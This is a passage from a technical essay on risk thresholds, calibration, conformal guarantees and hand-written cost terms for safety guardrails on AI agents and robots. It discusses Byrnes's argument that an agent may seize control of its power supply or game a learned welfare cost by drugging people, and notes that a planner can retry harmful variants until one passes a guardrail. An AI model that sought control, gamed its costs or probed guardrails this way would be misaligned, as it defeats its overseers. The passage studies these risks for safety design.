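The expected calibration error, which researchers often report, can hide such a problem. It groups predictions by their stated probability and averages the differences between stated and observed frequencies, weighted by the number of cases. If 95% of the estimates are exactly right and the other 5% give a risk of 0.5% when the true rate is 5%, the expected calibration error is only 0.2 percentage points. For high-risk applications, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest of these differences and would be 4.5 percentage points here.

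Some experiments suggest that energy-based training can itself improve calibration. In *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier to model the images as well as their labels. Its accuracy was 72.2%, against 74.2% for a comparable ordinary classifier, but it was nearly perfectly calibrated by the expected calibration error. *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar method to text. On average, the method reduced the expected calibration error from 10.2% to between 6.3% and 7.3%, depending on the definition of energy. Temperature scaling achieved 7.2% but needed extra labelled data.

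However, both groups trained the class probabilities by likelihood and used the energies to learn which inputs were typical, so the results don't show that designers can recover probabilities from energies trained without them. An average error of 6 percentage points is also too large to support a threshold of 1% without further evidence about the estimates near that threshold.

### When the cases change

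Guo and colleagues assume that the labelled cases come from the same distribution as the later ones, but an agent's situation can change. Suppose 1% of the actions in the labelled data do harm, and then attackers start feeding the agent malicious instructions, which raises the share to 5%. If the energy gaps of harmful actions and of harmless actions are each distributed as before, an action with an estimated risk of 0.9% now has a true risk of 4.5%. The designers can correct the estimates by changing b once they know the new base rate.

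In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), a large benchmark of image and other classifiers, Ovadia, Nado and Dillon found that traditional calibration after training falls short when the data change. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025), Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them under more realistic changes, such as images from different medical scanners or new geographical locations.

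One method that Roschewitz and colleagues tested uses the energy of the model's outputs to compute a separate temperature for each image, so the confidence can depend on how unusual the image is. The method also uses a small set of images unrelated to the task, so they gave the same images to the simpler methods for a fair comparison. For single models, adding these images was the most effective way to improve calibration on changed data, whichever method they used. This suggests that the extra images matter more than the energy formula. However, adding them often worsened calibration on the original kind of data, so a designer may have to choose which kind of data matters more.

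Another approach is to add a class for unfamiliar inputs to the classifier. *Energy-Based Open-World Uncertainty Modeling for Confidence Calibration* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) does this, using energy-based training to raise the new class's probability for inputs far from the training data. A guardrail built this way might return 0.5% for harm, 59.5% for no harm and 40% for unfamiliar. It could then reject the action as a precaution, but the 40% wouldn't measure how often unfamiliar actions do harm.

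### Computing the normalizing constant

If the model scores whole outcomes, designers can try to compute the risk from the energies as Z_harm / Z_all. They need a way to recognize harmful outcomes, but no record of how often actions did harm. However, Grathwohl and colleagues write that for most energy functions, one can't compute or even reliably estimate the normalizing constant, which here is Z_all.

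Z_harm is hard to estimate by random sampling. Suppose there are a million harmful outcomes, of which 100 have energy 0 and the rest have energy 20. With β = 1, Z_harm is almost exactly 100, and nearly all of it comes from the 100 low-energy outcomes. A designer who picks 1,000 outcomes at random, averages their weights and multiplies by a million has a 90% chance of missing all 100. The estimate is then 0.002, about 50,000 times too small, which makes the action look far safer than it is. The other 10% of attempts usually give about 1,000, which is ten times too large. A single estimate is therefore almost useless, even though the average over many attempts would be right.

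Annealed importance sampling tries to find the low-energy outcomes gradually. Lamb (2021) names it in *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* as one of two proposed ways to estimate Z. A run starts at an inverse temperature of 0, where every outcome has a weight of 1 and Z is simply the number of outcomes, N. The software then raises the inverse temperature to β in small steps. At each step k it does two things:

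1. It multiplies the run's weight by exp(−d_k E(y_k)), where d_k is the increase in inverse temperature and y_k is the current outcome.
2. It changes the outcome at random, in a way that favours low energies more strongly as the inverse temperature rises.

The estimate is N times the average final weight:

Z ≈ N × average over runs of exp( −Σ d_k E(y_k) ).

Like simple random sampling, this method is right on average but usually gives too low a figure when there are few runs, because most of the total weight belongs to rare runs that find the best outcomes. Underestimating Z_harm is dangerous because it lowers the estimated risk. Lamb's other method runs the process in reverse, starting from samples of the model, and tends to overestimate instead. A cautious designer could use the reverse method for Z_harm and the forward one for Z_all, so that both errors raise the estimated risk. Lamb notes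 that both methods are approximate and iterative, and a guardrail would have to repeat them for every action it checks.

Even with an exact value of the normalizing constant Z, the risk estimates will be wrong if the energies don't reflect how often harm occurs, so the designers still need labelled cases to check the estimates.

### Sampling futures and counting harms

A designer can avoid computing Z by sampling possible futures from the model and counting how many are harmful. With n independent samples and a true risk p, the typical error of the estimate, as a fraction of p, is

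√( (1 − p) / (n p) ).

If the risk is one in 10,000, a million sampled futures contain about 100 harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 10, so the risk estimate is typically off by 10%.

| True risk | Independent samples for a typical error of 10% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 900 |
| 1% | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 99,900 |
| 0.01% | About 1 million |

A guardrail doesn't always need a precise estimate of the probability of harm. If 299 independent samples from the model contain no harm, the designer can be 95% confident that the model's probability of harm is below 1%. The designer needs many more samples when the threshold is very low or the risk is close to it.

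Designers need fewer samples if they make harmful futures more common in the samples and correct for this when they count. In the ideal case, where half of the samples are harmful and all the harmful ones need the same correction, 100 samples are enough for a typical error of 10%, however rare the harm is. But this works only for routes to harm that the designers already know about, because other routes remain as rare in the samples as before.

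These figures also assume independent samples, which energy-based models usually can't provide directly. Grathwohl and colleagues use Langevin dynamics, which produces each sample by slightly changing the previous one:

next y = y − (η/2) × ∂E/∂y + random noise with variance η.

The second term moves y towards lower energy, and the noise lets it escape from low-energy regions. Each step starts from the previous y, so consecutive samples are similar. If the correlation between consecutive samples is 0.99 and shrinks by the same factor with each further step, 199 steps provide as much information as one independent sample. Matching the million samples in the table would then take 199 million steps.

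Slow mixing, where the sampler takes a long time to move between regions, can cause a worse error. Suppose the harmful outcomes have a total probability of one in 10,000 but form a separate low-energy region, which the sampler leaves after 10,000 steps on average. To spend the right share of its time in each region, the sampler must stay among the safe outcomes for about 100 million steps at a time. A run of a million steps that starts there has a 99% chance of never reaching the harmful region. In that case, the estimated probability of harm would be zero, and the samples would show no sign of the error.

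The sampler can also be biased. Grathwohl and colleagues note that researchers often choose the step size and the amount of noise separately, which speeds up training but means the samples no longer come from the correct distribution. With small steps, halving the variance of the noise has the same effect as doubling β, which can make an unlikely harm look far less likely than it is.

World models that generate futures directly, for example by drawing latent variables from a probability distribution, don't have the mixing problem. But their risk estimates are accurate only if the model is. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model trained on data in which a simulated car never drove into a certain danger zone. The model predicted that a car driving into the zone would jump to a safe place. Drawing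 a million futures from such a model would reduce the sampling error, but the risk estimate would still be wrong.

### Setting the cut-off by its error rate

If converting the energies is too difficult, designers can choose a cut-off by testing which cases pass. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) did this in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* to find images unlike a classifier's training data. They computed the free energy of the classifier's outputs, which they call a "non-probabilistic" score, and set the cut-off so that 95% of familiar images passed.

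For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, an energy cut-off let through an average of 33% of unfamiliar images, compared with 51% for a cut-off on the classifier's highest class probability. For the harder CIFAR-100 collection, energy was again better but still let through 74%, compared with 80% for the probability cut-off.

Liu and colleagues reduced these rates to 3% and 48% by training the classifier further to separate the energies of familiar and unfamiliar images. They first considered a loss with a single margin between the two groups, but found that the energies didn't settle even though the difference between them could be stable, which is a practical example of the offset problem. They therefore used a separate target for each group.

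A cut-off of this type controls how many familiar cases the guardrail rejects by mistake. It doesn't limit the risk of the cases that pass, because a familiar action can still be harmful, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction is a method for setting a cut-off with a guaranteed error rate. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) apply it to robots in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. The designers collect n harmful actions that they haven't used in training and compute a danger score for each. With energies, the score could be minus the energy gap. They choose the share δ of harmful actions that they are willing to miss, calculate

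k = δ(n + 1), rounded down,

and set the cut-off at the k-th lowest score. The guardrail rejects every action with a score at or above the cut-off.

If the new harmful action comes from the same distribution as the n known ones, the guarantee holds because its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. It falls below the cut-off only if it takes one of the lowest k places. The probability of this is at most k/(n + 1), which is never more than δ. Mootz and colleagues used 598 harmful actions and δ = 2%, so k was 11 and the bound was 11/599, or 1.8%.

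This method doesn't need β, because doubling all the energy gaps leaves their order unchanged. It also works for a raw energy with an offset that varies from action to action, as long as the designers fix the score before they calibrate it. But if the score separates harmful actions from harmless ones poorly, the guardrail has to reject many harmless actions to meet its guarantee about the harmful ones.

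The guarantee also requires at least 49 examples of harmful actions for a miss rate of 2% and 9,999 for 0.01%, but there are no examples of a disaster that has never happened. The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so the miss rate of one particular cut-off can be higher than δ. With 598 examples and k = 11, the miss rate typically varies by about half a percentage point.

### From a miss rate to a risk

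A miss rate is the probability that a harmful action passes. A guardrail with an absolute threshold needs the reverse, the probability that an action will do harm. Converting one into the other requires the share π of proposed actions that are harmful:

risk among admitted actions = mπ / ( mπ + r(1 − π) ),

where m is the share of harmful actions that pass and r is the share of harmless actions that pass.

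Take a guardrail that admits 5% of harmful actions and 40% of harmless ones. The table shows what happens to 10,000 proposals.

| Share of proposals that are harmful | Harmful actions admitted | Harmless actions admitted | Risk among admitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 3,920 | 0.25% |
| 20% | 100 | 3,200 | 3.0% |

The miss rate is 5% in both rows, but the risk among admitted actions is twelve times as high in the second. With C = 1%, the admitted actions satisfy the limit on average in the first row and violate it in the second. Rejecting more harmless actions increases the risk. If only 10% of them passed in the second row, the risk would rise to 11%, because the same 100 harmful actions would be among only 900 admitted ones.

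Conformal risk control extends the method from misses to other losses. The designers assign each case a loss between 0 and 1 that can't increase as the cut-off gets stricter. They then choose the most lenient cut-off at which, and at every stricter setting,

( n × average loss + 1 ) / (n + 1) ≤ the chosen limit.

The expected loss on a new case from the same distribution is then within the limit. This bounds the probability that a proposal is both harmful and admitted if the loss is 1 when the guardrail admits a harmful action and 0 otherwise, and if the n cases are ordinary proposals instead of only harmful ones. That probability is closer to what Bengio's guardrail is meant to control, and bounding it still doesn't require converting the energies.

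However, the limit applies to the average proposal. If 0.5% of 10,000 calibration proposals are harmful, a guardrail can admit every proposal and still satisfy a 1% limit. It would admit even an action that is almost certain to do harm. A threshold on that action's own probability of harm would block it. The bound also depends on the share of harmful proposals staying the same.

### Tests on robots

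Mootz and colleagues tested conformal thresholds with a planner that steers a ball through a simulated maze. The planner uses a JEPA world model, a type LeCun helped develop. A block sits somewhere in the maze, visible only in the camera images. The guardrail checks each action before the ball moves and brakes if it rejects it. An action counts as harmful if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking.

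The researchers compared guardrails that used three different representations of the camera images and the ball's motion. They used data from random actions to set every cut-off for a miss rate of 2%.

| Representation | Harmful actions admitted | Harmful actions involving the block admitted | Harmless actions rejected | Goals reached by the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
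| World model trained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

The overall miss rate was close to 2% in every case, as the theory predicts. But the guardrail that used the world model's own representation admitted 15.3% of the actions that were harmful because of the block, since that representation omitted the block. Mootz and colleagues confirmed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, where the same action was harmful in one scene and harmless in the other. This guardrail made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, rejecting the action in 484 pairs and admitting it in 116.

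In the recorded data, 16.8% of actions were harmful. At the rates in the table, the risk among admitted actions is roughly 0.5% for both the first and third guardrails. An average risk of 0.5% can therefore hide a serious weakness in one situation, even when the conformal guarantee holds.

The choice of representation also affected how useful the robot was. Without a guardrail, the planner reached 72% of reachable goals, but about 48% of all its attempts ended in a collision. With the guardrail that used the separate encoder, it still reached 72%, and about 7% of attempts ended in a collision. The other two guardrails had fewer collisions, partly because they stopped the ball so often that most attempts never reached the goal. A stricter miss rate makes this excessive blocking worse. At 0.2%, the guardrail with the separate encoder rejected 28% of harmless actions, and the one with the world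 model's own representation rejected 67%.

Seo and colleagues use conformal prediction to limit a different error, false alarms. Their system, UNISafe, trains several predictors and treats strong disagreement between them as a sign that the world model is in an unfamiliar situation. They had no labelled examples of unfamiliar situations, so they set the threshold with familiar data only. The guarantee therefore doesn't limit how many dangers the system misses.

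UNISafe still helped in a simulated task where a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without making the top one fall. The arm failed in 41% of 1,000 attempts without a guardrail, 30% with an earlier guardrail that ignored the model's uncertainty, and 20% with UNISafe. The share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 1% to 8%. In a simpler test with a simulated car, raising the calibrated threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states the system recognized from 95% to 43%. Such sensitivity makes it risky to pick a cut-off on an uncalibrated score by hand. Seo and colleagues claim a statistical guarantee only for detecting unfamiliar predictions, not for the safety of the whole system.

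Cao and Bansal (2026) warn in *When World Models Lie* that indirect signs of uncertainty may miss the prediction errors that matter for safety. Their guardrail compares the world model's predictions with what the robot observes next. It uses recent errors to estimate how wrong the next prediction could be, and judges safety by the worst case within that range. This adaptive form of conformal prediction can respond to changing conditions, but it controls the error rate over a long run, not at each step. It suits prediction errors, which are frequent and often harmless, better than disasters that a guardrail must prevent the first time.

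Mootz and colleagues have not yet extended their guarantee from random actions to actions that a planner proposes. The difference matters because a planner can keep searching after a rejection. If it tries ten harmful variations of a plan, and each has an independent 2% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 18%.

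## Whether hand-written cost terms can stand in for risk estimates

Designers who can't turn energies into reliable probabilities might try to do without risk estimates by writing safety into the planner's costs, as LeCun proposes. They can use either a penalty, which raises the total cost of a harmful plan but still lets the planner choose it if the task is valuable enough, or a hard constraint, which rules out the plan whatever it would achieve.

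### Penalties and the size of the prize

Take a planner that gains G from completing a task and pays a penalty of 100 if harm occurs. If the probability of harm is p, the expected value of the plan is G − 100p. The planner therefore prefers the plan to doing nothing whenever

p < G / 100.

In the earlier planning example, the hospital's agent valued every 100 gigabytes of freed disk space at 1. The risk it accepts depends on how much space it has to free:

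| Space to free | Gain | Highest risk with a penalty of 100 | Highest risk with C = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 gigabytes | 0.5 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 gigabytes | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 5,000 gigabytes | 50 | 50% | 1% |
| 12,000 gigabytes | 120 | 100% | 1% |

For the smallest job, the penalty is stricter than the threshold. For the largest, the planner accepts certain harm.

The planner's trade is sensible if 100 correctly measures how bad the harm is, in the same units as the gain. A 1% threshold can seem arbitrary by comparison, since it blocks an action with a 1.1% risk however much good it would do and allows one with a 0.9% risk that would do almost none. But few people would agree on how many gigabytes of disk space a hospital's patient records are worth, and a fixed limit is meant to hold even when the gain is large.

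A penalty represents only how bad a harm is, so the planner still has to estimate how likely it is. If the world model underestimates p by a factor of ten, a planner with a gain of 5 will accept a true risk of up to 50% instead of 5%. A planner that predicts only the most likely future does even worse, because a harm with a 30% chance doesn't appear in that future and the plan incurs no penalty.

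*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that for any tolerated level of risk above zero, a large enough penalty makes the best policy (rule for choosing actions) stay within it. In the simple example, the penalty must be at least the largest possible gain divided by the threshold C, which is 5,000 for a maximum gain of 50 and C = 1%. With that penalty, the planner accepts a risk of at most 0.02% for a gain of 1, which is 50 times stricter than the threshold. If a new task offered a gain of 500, the planner would accept a risk of up to 10%.

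Ruling out harm completely requires a further assumption. *The Oversight Game* (2025) shows that a finite penalty can make every optimal policy safe if each unsafe policy has at least a probability η of a violation. The penalty must then exceed the maximum cost of a safe policy divided by η. With a maximum cost of 50 and η = 1%, a penalty above 5,000 is enough. If some unsafe policy has only a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the penalty must exceed 50 million. Without a minimum probability, any finite penalty may leave some unsafe policy whose risk is low enough for it to be optimal.

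Designers could instead penalize only the excess over a limit. Suppose each additional percentage point of risk brings a gain of s, and the penalty is a weight ρ times the square of the excess over C. The planner then maximizes

s × p − ρ × (p − C)²,

with p and C in percentage points. The best choice is p = C + s/(2ρ), which is above the limit for every finite ρ. With s = 2 and C = 1, a weight of 1 leads to a risk of 2%, and a weight of 100 to 1.01%. A penalty proportional to the excess itself keeps the risk at exactly C once ρ is greater than s, but the designer has to know s, which differs between tasks. *CSPO* (2026) makes the general point that smooth penalties typically match a true constraint only as the weight goes to infinity. Large weights can also make training noisier and the resulting behaviour overly cautious. And a penalty on the excess over C has to start from an estimate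 of p, which is what the designer hoped to avoid.

The units of a hand-written cost are as arbitrary as those of an energy. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) reports that experiments with an agent that had to avoid holes needed a larger penalty weight to get similar results when the cost of a hole was lowered. There is no standard weight either. In its comparison with penalty methods, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a penalty of 1 for leaving the safe region in one version and 1,000 in another.

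### When a cost is a risk estimate

There is one case in which an expected cost is exactly a probability of harm. Let the cost c be 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Then

E[c] = 1 × P(H = 1) + 0 × P(H = 0) = P(H = 1).

If the model used to compute the expected cost is calibrated, limiting that cost to 0.01 is the same rule as limiting the probability of harm to C = 1%. The designer defines what counts as harm, and its probability comes from the model.

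Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, usually express such limits as a constrained Markov decision process. The agent moves between states, collecting rewards and incurring costs. It must maximize its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost at or below a limit d. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven versions of the safety constraint, and their differences affect whether d can be read as a risk.

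In a common version, the cost is 1 for every step the agent spends in an unsafe state. Wachi and colleagues connect this to a probability with a form of Boole's inequality:

P(at least one unsafe state) ≤ expected number of unsafe states.

A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps therefore also limits the probability of reaching any unsafe state, but it can be much too strict. Suppose the hospital's backup server has a 1% chance of going down and would then stay down for 20 steps. The expected number of unsafe steps is 0.2, so a limit of 0.01 would reject the plan even though the probability of an outage is only 1%. The two quantities are equal if the episode ends at the first unsafe state.

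Discounting can cause the opposite error, an underestimate of risk. Many algorithms multiply the cost at step t by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1, so that later costs count for less. With γ = 0.99, a harm with a cost of 1 at step 100 counts for only 0.37, so a limit of 0.01 on the expected cost allows a 2.7% probability of that harm. At step 500, the same harm counts for less than 0.007, so the limit allows it even if it is certain to happen.

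Costs can also reflect how severe a harm is. If each lost record adds 1 to the cost, a limit of 0.01 on the average cost allows a 1% chance of losing one record or a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10,000. This can be an advantage over a single yes-or-no harm event, which treats both losses alike. A designer can also define several harm events, though, each with its own limit. But a limit on the average cost doesn't limit the cost of any particular run, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out about its own guarantee.

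Some researchers constrain the probability of a violation directly. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives bounds indicating that this gives a better trade-off between safety and performance than limiting cumulative cost. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that limiting a suitable cost can also limit this probability, but that the two constraints are not equivalent.

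Software can also adjust the penalty weight during training until the expected cost meets the limit. The penalty then acts like a threshold for that task, but its weight is no longer hand-written, and adjusting it requires an estimate of the expected cost. *FAITH* (2026) points out that safety and performance still compete within the same optimization, which is one reason to check the agent's chosen actions separately.

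### Hard constraints without probabilities

The best argument for hand-written safety terms comes from control engineering, where some methods guarantee safety without probabilities. These methods need a known model of how the system moves and a limit on how far disturbances can push it.

A control barrier function h assigns a number to every state, zero or above if the state is safe and negative if it isn't. For a hospital delivery robot, h could be the distance to the nearest wall. One simple rule is that the robot may use up at most half of its remaining distance in a step. If a disturbance can push it at most w closer to the wall than planned, the rule becomes

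planned h(next state) ≥ ½ × h(current state) + w.

The actual distance is then at least half the current one, so a robot that starts with h above zero can never reach the wall. With w = 0.05 m, a robot 2 m away must plan to be at least 1.05 m away after the next step, and will actually be at least 1 m away.

This rule works only if the robot can always obey it, and a heavy robot may not be able to stop in time. Reachability analysis deals with this by working out which states are already hopeless. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the standard equation,

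V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over actions a of V(next state) },

where ℓ(s) is negative if the system has already failed. V is the worst value of ℓ that the system will encounter even if it does its best from now on. Say the robot is moving towards a wall at 3 m per step and can reduce its speed by 1 m per step before each move. It then travels another 2 m and 1 m before it stops. At a distance of 2.5 m, it hasn't hit anything yet, so ℓ is 2.5, but V is −0.5 and a collision is inevitable. At 4 m, V is 1, and the robot can still avoid the wall.

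If the assumptions hold, these guarantees have an advantage over a threshold on risk. A threshold permits some risk with every action, and that risk adds up, whereas a robot that satisfies the barrier condition at every step stays safe no matter how many steps it takes. The guarantees also don't require anyone to choose a prior or collect examples of collisions.

The same idea applies to the two-copy rule. Suppose that at most one copy of a record can fail in any hour and that the agent can always replace it within the hour. If every record starts with two copies, the hospital never loses a record, and the designers don't need to estimate how often disks fail. But a flood could destroy both copies at once, and by assuming that this can't happen, the designers have implicitly judged it too unlikely to matter. If such an event has a one in 100,000 chance of happening each hour, the chance that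 it happens within a year is about 8%.

### What a fixed margin hides

Engineers often allow for errors by adding a safety margin. Suppose the delivery robot has to plan for a clearance of 0.31 m from the wall, and its position error towards the wall follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. It hits the wall if the error exceeds the clearance:

P(collision) = P(error > 0.31) = 1 − Φ(0.31 / σ),

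where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For σ = 0.1 m, the margin is 3.1 standard deviations, and the risk is 0.1%. If σ is really 0.2 m, perhaps because the floor is wet, the margin is only 1.55 standard deviations and the risk is about 6%. The planner can't register the difference, because its cost is zero in both cases.

The usual fix is a chance constraint, in which the designer sets the acceptable probability of a collision and the software calculates the clearance. A limit of 0.1% requires a clearance of 3.09 standard deviations.

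| Standard deviation of the error | Risk with a fixed clearance of 0.31 m | Clearance needed for a risk of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | Less than one in a billion | 0.15 m |
| 0.1 m | 0.1% | 0.31 m |
| 0.2 m | 6% | 0.62 m |
| 0.3 m | 15% | 0.93 m |

The fixed margin is also wider than necessary when the sensors are good. With σ = 0.05 m, it rules out passages that the robot could safely use.

However, a chance constraint brings back the risk estimate. The software has to know σ and the shape of the distribution, and the shape matters a great deal for rare events. If the designer knows only that the mean error is zero and the standard deviation is σ, the strongest general bound is Cantelli's inequality,

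P(error ≥ kσ) ≤ 1 / (1 + k²).

To get this below 0.1%, k has to be about 31.6. With σ = 0.1 m, the robot needs 3.2 m of clearance, ten times the clearance needed under the bell curve, so it would hardly fit in a hospital corridor.

The constraint is harder to handle when it covers a whole path. Wachi and colleagues write that researchers rarely solve such problems directly and mostly rely on approximations or extra assumptions. Mestres and colleagues estimate the probability from simulated attempts. Their theorem requires at least about 88,000 attempts per training update to keep the constraint's sampling error within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence, and almost 9 million to keep it within 0.1 percentage points. They used the method to train a humanoid robot and a small drone in simulation and then ran both in the real world without further training, but they acknowledge that the practical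 version didn't meet all the theorem's conditions.

### Constraints in learned world models

Barrier functions and reachability analysis assume a known model, whereas LeCun wants the agent to learn its model. Robotics researchers have begun to test what happens to these methods' guarantees when the model is learned. In a simulated task, Nakamura and colleagues had a robot arm lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling either. They trained the arm with a penalty for toppling a block and tuned the weight of that penalty along with the rest of the reward. They then added filters that could override the arm's actions, including one that limited an estimated risk of failure and another that used reachability analysis inside a learned world model.

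| Method | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk limit of 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk limit of 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Reachability | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The tuned penalty was the least safe of the four. The reachability filter, which doesn't compute a probability, was the most useful by a wide margin, so a hard constraint can work better than a limit on rough risk estimates. But each row covers only 50 attempts, and the 2-point difference in toppled blocks between the last two rows is a single attempt. The researchers also set the risk limits by hand and applied them to each action instead of the whole attempt, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a well-calibrated estimate would perform.

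The reachability filter also loses much of the classical guarantee, and it still let the arm topple a block in a fifth of the attempts. In theory, it should intervene when V reaches 0, but Nakamura and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.4 in this simulation and at 0.3 on a real robot. They note that engineers often add such a margin for numerical errors and delays. They trained ℓ with a form of hinge loss, so a value of 0.4 does not correspond to any particular probability of failure.

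An incomplete world model can make these filters too cautious, which is inconvenient, or not cautious enough, which is dangerous. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a model on a simulated car that never turned right, the filter treated states as hopeless if the only escape was a right turn. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal tested the dangerous error with a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The world model therefore underestimated how far the car would travel in each step. The car crashed with a standard filter, which didn't respond enough to the change. It also crashed with the filter by Seo and colleagues, because the predictors whose disagreement should have triggered a warning were all wrong in the same way.

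Cao and Bansal's filter, which tracks the world model's recent errors, became more cautious and steered the car away from the obstacle. On a real robot arm whose camera images arrived late, it prevented at least twice as many failures as any other filter. They state that the method gives no formal safety guarantee, because it can react only after the predictions start to go wrong.

### The objection that nobody knows which costs to write

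All of this assumes that someone can write down what the agent must avoid. Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, argues in the forum post *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows how to do this for a powerful and general agent.

Byrnes first objects to some of the costs LeCun suggests in his 2022 position paper, which mentions equivalents of pain, hunger and curiosity. An agent built to avoid an empty battery has a reason to take control of its own power supply if it predicts that people might not recharge it. Pain and curiosity give it similar reasons to seek control. Alignment researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different goals can all make control useful.

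LeCun also suggests costs that would make the agent kind, such as a lower cost when people nearby are happy. He doesn't explain in the paper how to compute them, so Byrnes reconstructs a possible method. People watch videos from the robot's cameras and rate how happy, how much in pain and how appreciative the humans in them are. The designers train a neural network to predict these ratings, freeze it and install it as a cost term. An agent that strapped people to beds and kept them on heroin drips might then get excellent scores, because its victims would seem happy and keep thanking it.

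The frozen network and the critic, which predicts future costs, both have to evaluate situations unlike any in their training data. Byrnes adds that the planner makes this worse, because it searches for plans with low predicted costs and will tend to find any plan that either network wrongly scores as good. He compares this to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a neural network, though here the planner's search can find them without anyone intending it.

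Byrnes anticipates the reply that designers could leave out pain, hunger and curiosity. He answers that curiosity may be essential for learning, and that ordinary goals such as designing a better solar cell create the same incentives. He also argues that researchers should settle this detail before they build the rest, rather than leave it for later as a position paper naturally would, because it may turn out to be unsolvable.

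One commenter points out that the cost module probably receives the world model's internal representation instead of raw video. Byrnes accepts that this might help, but sees a new difficulty because the representation changes as the world model learns, while the cost module that reads it has to stay fixed. Even a rule as plain as the two-copy rule could count copies correctly today and miscount them after the world model changes how it represents a file.

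Commenters on a second forum post, *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, say LeCun believes that engineers will develop safety by trial and error and that safeguards will let people recover if an AI system behaves badly. The post adds that an agent that plans explicitly is easier to supervise, because people or software could search its plans for catastrophic states before it acts. Several commenters doubt that anyone could read the plans of a large learned model so easily. The search would also need a definition of "catastrophic", so it moves the specification problem to the supervisor.

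Byrnes's objection is strongest against cost terms meant to capture human welfare in general. It is weaker against a narrow guardrail like the two-copy rule, which doesn't have to make the agent kind. But a planner can satisfy a narrow rule without achieving its purpose, for example by putting both copies on the same disk. Trial and error would probably reveal that problem in a test without serious harm, but it is a poor way to find mistakes that are catastrophic the first time they happen.

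Research on robots suggests that cost terms are difficult to write by hand even for small household accidents. Nakamura and colleagues wanted a robot arm to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. They considered it extremely difficult to write a function describing a spill, so they labelled images by hand and trained a classifier. With their filter, a poorly trained robot spilled sweets 64% less often, but still spilled them in about a quarter of 15 attempts. All but one of those spills lost less than 5% of the bag, and a yes-or-no definition of harm would not distinguish them from the larger one.

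### Specifying harm in the probabilistic design

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose has the same problem, because it can't estimate the probability of a harm event H until H has been given a meaning. But it handles ambiguity in that meaning differently, with a posterior that covers the possible interpretations of H as well as the possible states of the world. This is meant to stop the system from committing to a wrong interpretation.

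The hospital's description of the harm event is ambiguous. "Patient records become unrecoverable within a day" could mean that the records are permanently lost within a day, or that recovering them would take more than a day. The agent proposes moving some records to an archive that usually takes two days to restore.

| Interpretation | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can ever recover the records | 95% | 0.1% |
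| Recovery takes more than a day | 5% | 90% |

The average probability of harm is 4.6%, so a guardrail with a threshold of C = 1% rejects the move. The cautious rule with a plausibility cut-off of α = 0.04 keeps both interpretations and gives a 90% probability of harm. A designer who writes a cost term must choose an interpretation in advance. If the code implements the first one, the planner will almost always find a cost of zero and go ahead.

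Designers of cost terms can be cautious too, by writing a separate constraint for each interpretation and requiring the agent to satisfy them all. But LeCun's costs can't change, so every far-fetched interpretation on the list permanently blocks actions, whereas updating the posterior can rule out an interpretation when the evidence counts against it.

Some recent filters have adjustable constraints. In *AnySafe* (2025), the user shows the robot an image of a situation to avoid, and the filter treats sufficiently similar states as failures. The designer therefore doesn't have to predict every hazard, but someone still has to set the similarity threshold. *AnySafe* calibrates that threshold, but it is a limit on resemblance to an image, not on the probability of harm.

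The posterior's advantage depends on having evidence about what people meant. Disk logs can show whether a second copy exists, but learning which kind of loss the hospital's staff had in mind takes labelled examples or answers from the staff. Bengio and colleagues consider labelling many examples by hand impractical. They propose that the system learn to translate sentences into random variables, which they list among their open problems. Until that problem is solved, the weights on the interpretations come mostly from the prior. If the prior probability of the second interpretation had been 0.5% instead of 5%, the average probability of harm would be 0.55%, and the guardrail would let the agent archive the records.

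## Whether the estimated probabilities can be trusted at the threshold

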